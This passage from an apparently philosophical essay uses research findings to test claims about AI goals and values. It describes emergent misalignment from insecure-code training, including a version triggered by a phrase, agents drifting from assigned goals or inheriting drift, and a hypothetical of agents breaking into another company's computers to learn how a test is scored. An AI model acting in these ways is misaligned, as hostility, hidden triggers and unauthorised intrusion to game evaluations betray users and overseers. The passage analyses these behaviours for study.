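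Whether this supports premise (1), that relations to the environment constitute goals, depends on what counts as the agent. The network's preferences change with its situation while its stored parameters stay the same, so anyone who counts only the parameters as the agent can say that its preferences partly consist in its relation to a task. But the prompt is also an input that alters the network's internal activity. If the agent is the whole running computation, the task has caused a different internal state.

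Trhlik and colleagues did not try to determine whether context had changed a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user expected. Their results show that context has a causal effect on a model's choices, but whether it also changes the model's goals is therefore uncertain.

### Narrow training and drifting goals

Further training on one task can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Training on flawed code that the user had openly requested for a computer security class did not have this effect.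 Another version learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and its answers to other questions became hostile mainly when that phrase was present.

The training caused the change. Developers who use this method cannot choose a model's values one at a time, because changing one kind of conduct may also change others. This counts somewhat against the likelihood reading, since some combinations of values will be easier to produce than others. But it gives little support to premise (2), that whatever fixes an agent's goals also limits its intelligence, because the hostile model could still write code and hold a conversation. It is also unclear whether the model acquired a new goal or learned to play a villain, since a model that says humans should be enslaved may do nothing to enslave them.

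Goals can also change while an agent is working. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, gave language-model agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but all the models drifted to some extent. In one setting, stating the goal more forcefully nearly eliminated the drift, but this was not enough when the agents had first spent time pursuing an instrumental goal.

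To find out why, the researchers replaced that period with a single long message that repeated one token. The agents drifted less, so the text's length alone could not explain the drift. When the researchers instead replaced the agents' own earlier replies with repeated random sentences, the agents drifted more. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly continuing patterns in the text before them.

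*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer agents are harder to distract. In a stock-trading simulation, they mostly kept to their task of maximising profits for a fictional hedge fund, even under pressure. But when researchers gave them a record in which weaker agents had already drifted from that goal, they often continued the drift instead of returning to the goal.

A new clerk who takes over a file may likewise repeat his predecessor's mistakes. He probably thinks the file shows how the office wants the task done, though he might have stopped caring about it. The experiments show that context affects an agent's behavior, but they similarly leave it unclear whether the agent's goal has changed. The agent would drift in the same way if it had never firmly held the final goal as it would if it had held the goal and lost it.

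Investigators would face this problem outside simulations too. Suppose some agents broke into another company's computers during a test, apparently to learn how the test was scored and not to steal the answers. That might be the best explanation, but investigators could not tell from one unusual setting whether the agents would pursue the same aim elsewhere, or whether it was a final goal or a means to a better score.

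### Whether human values come by default

The same experiments can test Heylighen's claim that language models absorb human values from text and so give ethical answers by default. The growing similarity between models' preferences fits the first part of this claim, as does Trhlik and colleagues' finding that, in every context, models tend to prefer saving lives to gaining money, and gaining money to being in debt. Ajayi and colleagues found that models with time to reason were most consistent about the survival of people and other species, at 89 per cent, and least consistent about personal freedom and religion, at 39 and 43 per cent. People disagree about these last two subjects, so the models may have absorbed human disagreements as well as human values.

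The evidence that models give ethical answers by default is weaker. Few people would defend GPT-4o's valuations of lives in different countries. Betley and colleagues made a well-behaved model hostile with only a few thousand examples, none of which recommended hostility. Heylighen thinks that developers must supplement default behaviour by training models to refuse harmful requests, and that they can retrain a model that keeps making the same mistake. But if retraining can improve a model's values that easily, it can also make them worse.

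His doubt that a single utility function could describe everything a model values is better supported. He expects a model's answers to look inconsistent across prompts, and regards this as a strength because different situations call for different priorities. The shifts between a school essay and a news article are roughly what he would predict. Still, one ranking can work well within a fixed setting, where the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices.

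Heylighen also distinguishes the "acquired preferences" of AI systems from the "inherent values" of organisms, which he thinks are more persistent because they serve survival. Agents that drop their assigned goal after reading a weaker agent's record seem to support this view. But newer agents keep the same goal under direct pressure, although they have no body to maintain, so something other than a need to survive must make their goals persist.
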